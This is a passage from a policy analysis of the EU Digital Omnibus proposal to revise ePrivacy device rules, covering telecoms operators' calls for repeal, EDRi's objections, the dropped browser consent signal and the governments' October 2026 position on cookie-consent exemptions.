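Telecoms operators want to repeal the whole Directive. Their associations, Connect Europe and GSMA (2026), would keep the principle of confidentiality but move it into general EU law. They argue that a law from 2002 does not suit cloud and AI services, and that its rules on traffic and location data put telecoms operators at a disadvantage because they don't apply to other digital companies. They also say the Directive holds back spam filters and anti-fraud tools.

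Part of this complaint is out of date, because the Directive has also covered messaging services such as WhatsApp since December 2020. That is why they need an exception from the rules on content and traffic data to search for abuse material. The operators have a better case on location data, where the Directive has a special rule for networks. But there is good reason to be stricter with networks, because a phone cannot receive calls unless the network has its approximate location, whereas its owner can refuse to share her location with a weather app. An exemption for spam and fraud filters would deal with the practical problem without a repeal.

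The operators and EDRi agree that the Commission's proposal would oddly apply a looser rule to personal data on a phone than to non-personal data. The operators want to abolish the stricter rule, while EDRi wants to keep it for both kinds of data.

### EDRi's case for a single device rule

Under the current law, an authority can start by checking something it can observe, which is whether a site stored or read information on a phone before the user agreed. EDRi's March position paper, *The Digital Omnibus and ePrivacy* (2026), argues that the proposal would make the authority's finding depend much more on the company's own assessment of its data and purposes.

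The proposal does not define "leads to", which is a large part of the problem. Suppose an app reads a phone's screen size, language and battery level. None of these identifies the owner, but together they may be unusual enough for someone to recognise her phone again, which is called fingerprinting. When the app reads them, its maker may not know whether someone will combine them later.

EDRi also sees a possible gap between the two laws. Article 5(3) would not cover information that only later "leads to" the processing of personal data, while Article 88a would apply to the processing itself. A company could argue that neither article covered the initial reading of information from the device. This is EDRi's strongest legal objection. A single rule for all information on a device would avoid the gap.

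Authorities would also find it hard to check whether companies keep to the exemptions, because the same software can count visitors, detect attacks and build advertising profiles. They can see that a site read data from a phone, but not what the company did with it afterwards. EDRi therefore wants technical limits on audience measurement, including immediate aggregation and bans on fingerprinting, lasting identifiers and reuse for advertising or AI training. It wants similar limits on security checks, which it fears could otherwise be used to justify widespread scanning of devices.

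The current rule is less clear than EDRi suggests. Truth on the Market complains that the EDPB reads Article 5(3) so broadly that even codes in web addresses and ordinary browser transmissions can require consent. Companies also already decide for themselves, at least at first, what is "strictly necessary" for a service, though the proposal would give their assessments a larger role.

EDRi blames cookie banner fatigue on widespread tracking, manipulative design and weak enforcement, and says cookies are becoming less important as companies turn to other tracking methods. These causes explain most banners on commercial sites, but not why a small museum should need one just to count visitors to its website. A narrow exemption would solve cases like this.

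In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi was willing to support the substance of Articles 88a and 88b if they stayed in the ePrivacy Directive and had stronger safeguards. It wanted browser signals to bind companies from the start, work in apps as well as on websites, and apply to the media too.

"Reopening basic protections" therefore fairly describes what the Commission proposed for devices. The proposal would replace the main rule for personal data on people's phones and let companies do more without asking. The official view, as summarised in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, is that the changes are technical and preserve the same standard of protection. This view understates the changes. But the proposal would also have strengthened some protections, because a binding browser signal would make it much easier to refuse tracking.

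### How the browser signal disappeared

The governments' first draft, in February 2026, left the device provisions unchanged. Tar and Bertuzzi reported that in March the governments had doubts about moving ePrivacy rules into the GDPR. A later draft still moved them and dropped the browser signal, according to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*.

Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, also linked the decision to intensive lobbying. Germany and France warned that the signal could harm the European economy. Agence Europe's *European media associations call for changes to consent model* reports that media associations called the Commission's limits "disproportionate and unworkable". The associations feared that browser makers would come between publishers and their readers.

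The publishers' fear is reasonable, since Google makes the most widely used browser and also sells advertising. But Google lobbied against the signal, which suggests it expected to lose more from refusals than it would gain from controlling the settings. EDRi had proposed addressing the publishers' concern by making browsers and operating systems accept signals from independent privacy tools.

In September nineteen digital rights groups defended part of the omnibus against the governments, asking lawmakers to adopt the Commission's proposal on cookie consent. They considered it the only real simplification in the package, according to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*.

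The position the governments agreed on 21 October keeps the device rule in Article 5(3) of the Directive, as EDRi had wanted, but leaves out the browser signal. Cornelißen lists six purposes that would not require consent. They are the Commission's four, audience measurement by media services, and the measurement of advertising matched to the page instead of the reader. The EDPB and EDPS had asked for an exemption to encourage that kind of advertising.

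The new exemption for a site's own visitor statistics is narrower than the Commission's version. The data must be anonymous and aggregated, and the site may not share it, combine it with other companies' data or use it for anything else. These limits meet several of EDRi's demands. Media services would have more freedom and could use coded data, as long as they did not track readers beyond their own service.

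The governments kept one-click refusal but shortened to four months the time a site must wait before asking again. Germany had wanted three months, with exceptions that would let sites ask sooner, Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The four-month rule may help less than it seems to, because sites usually record a refusal in a cookie, and people who regularly delete their cookies to protect their privacy would see the banners again.

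Because the rule would stay in a directive, each country would also have to write the changes into its own law within 24 months. Data protection authorities would supervise the rule in every country, but some of the national differences that the Commission complained about could remain.

The browser signal could still return in Parliament, where the industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the file. MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* describes a draft report that would strengthen privacy protections. Members then proposed many amendments, and noyb's *Ranking* analyses more than 1,000 on the GDPR and ePrivacy. The camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

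The ban on intercepting messages may be debated later. *EU ePrivacy rules could be revisited after simplification package, commission says* (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission told governments in January it could review the remaining parts of the Directive after the omnibus. Telecoms operators would then have another chance to seek the Directive's repeal.
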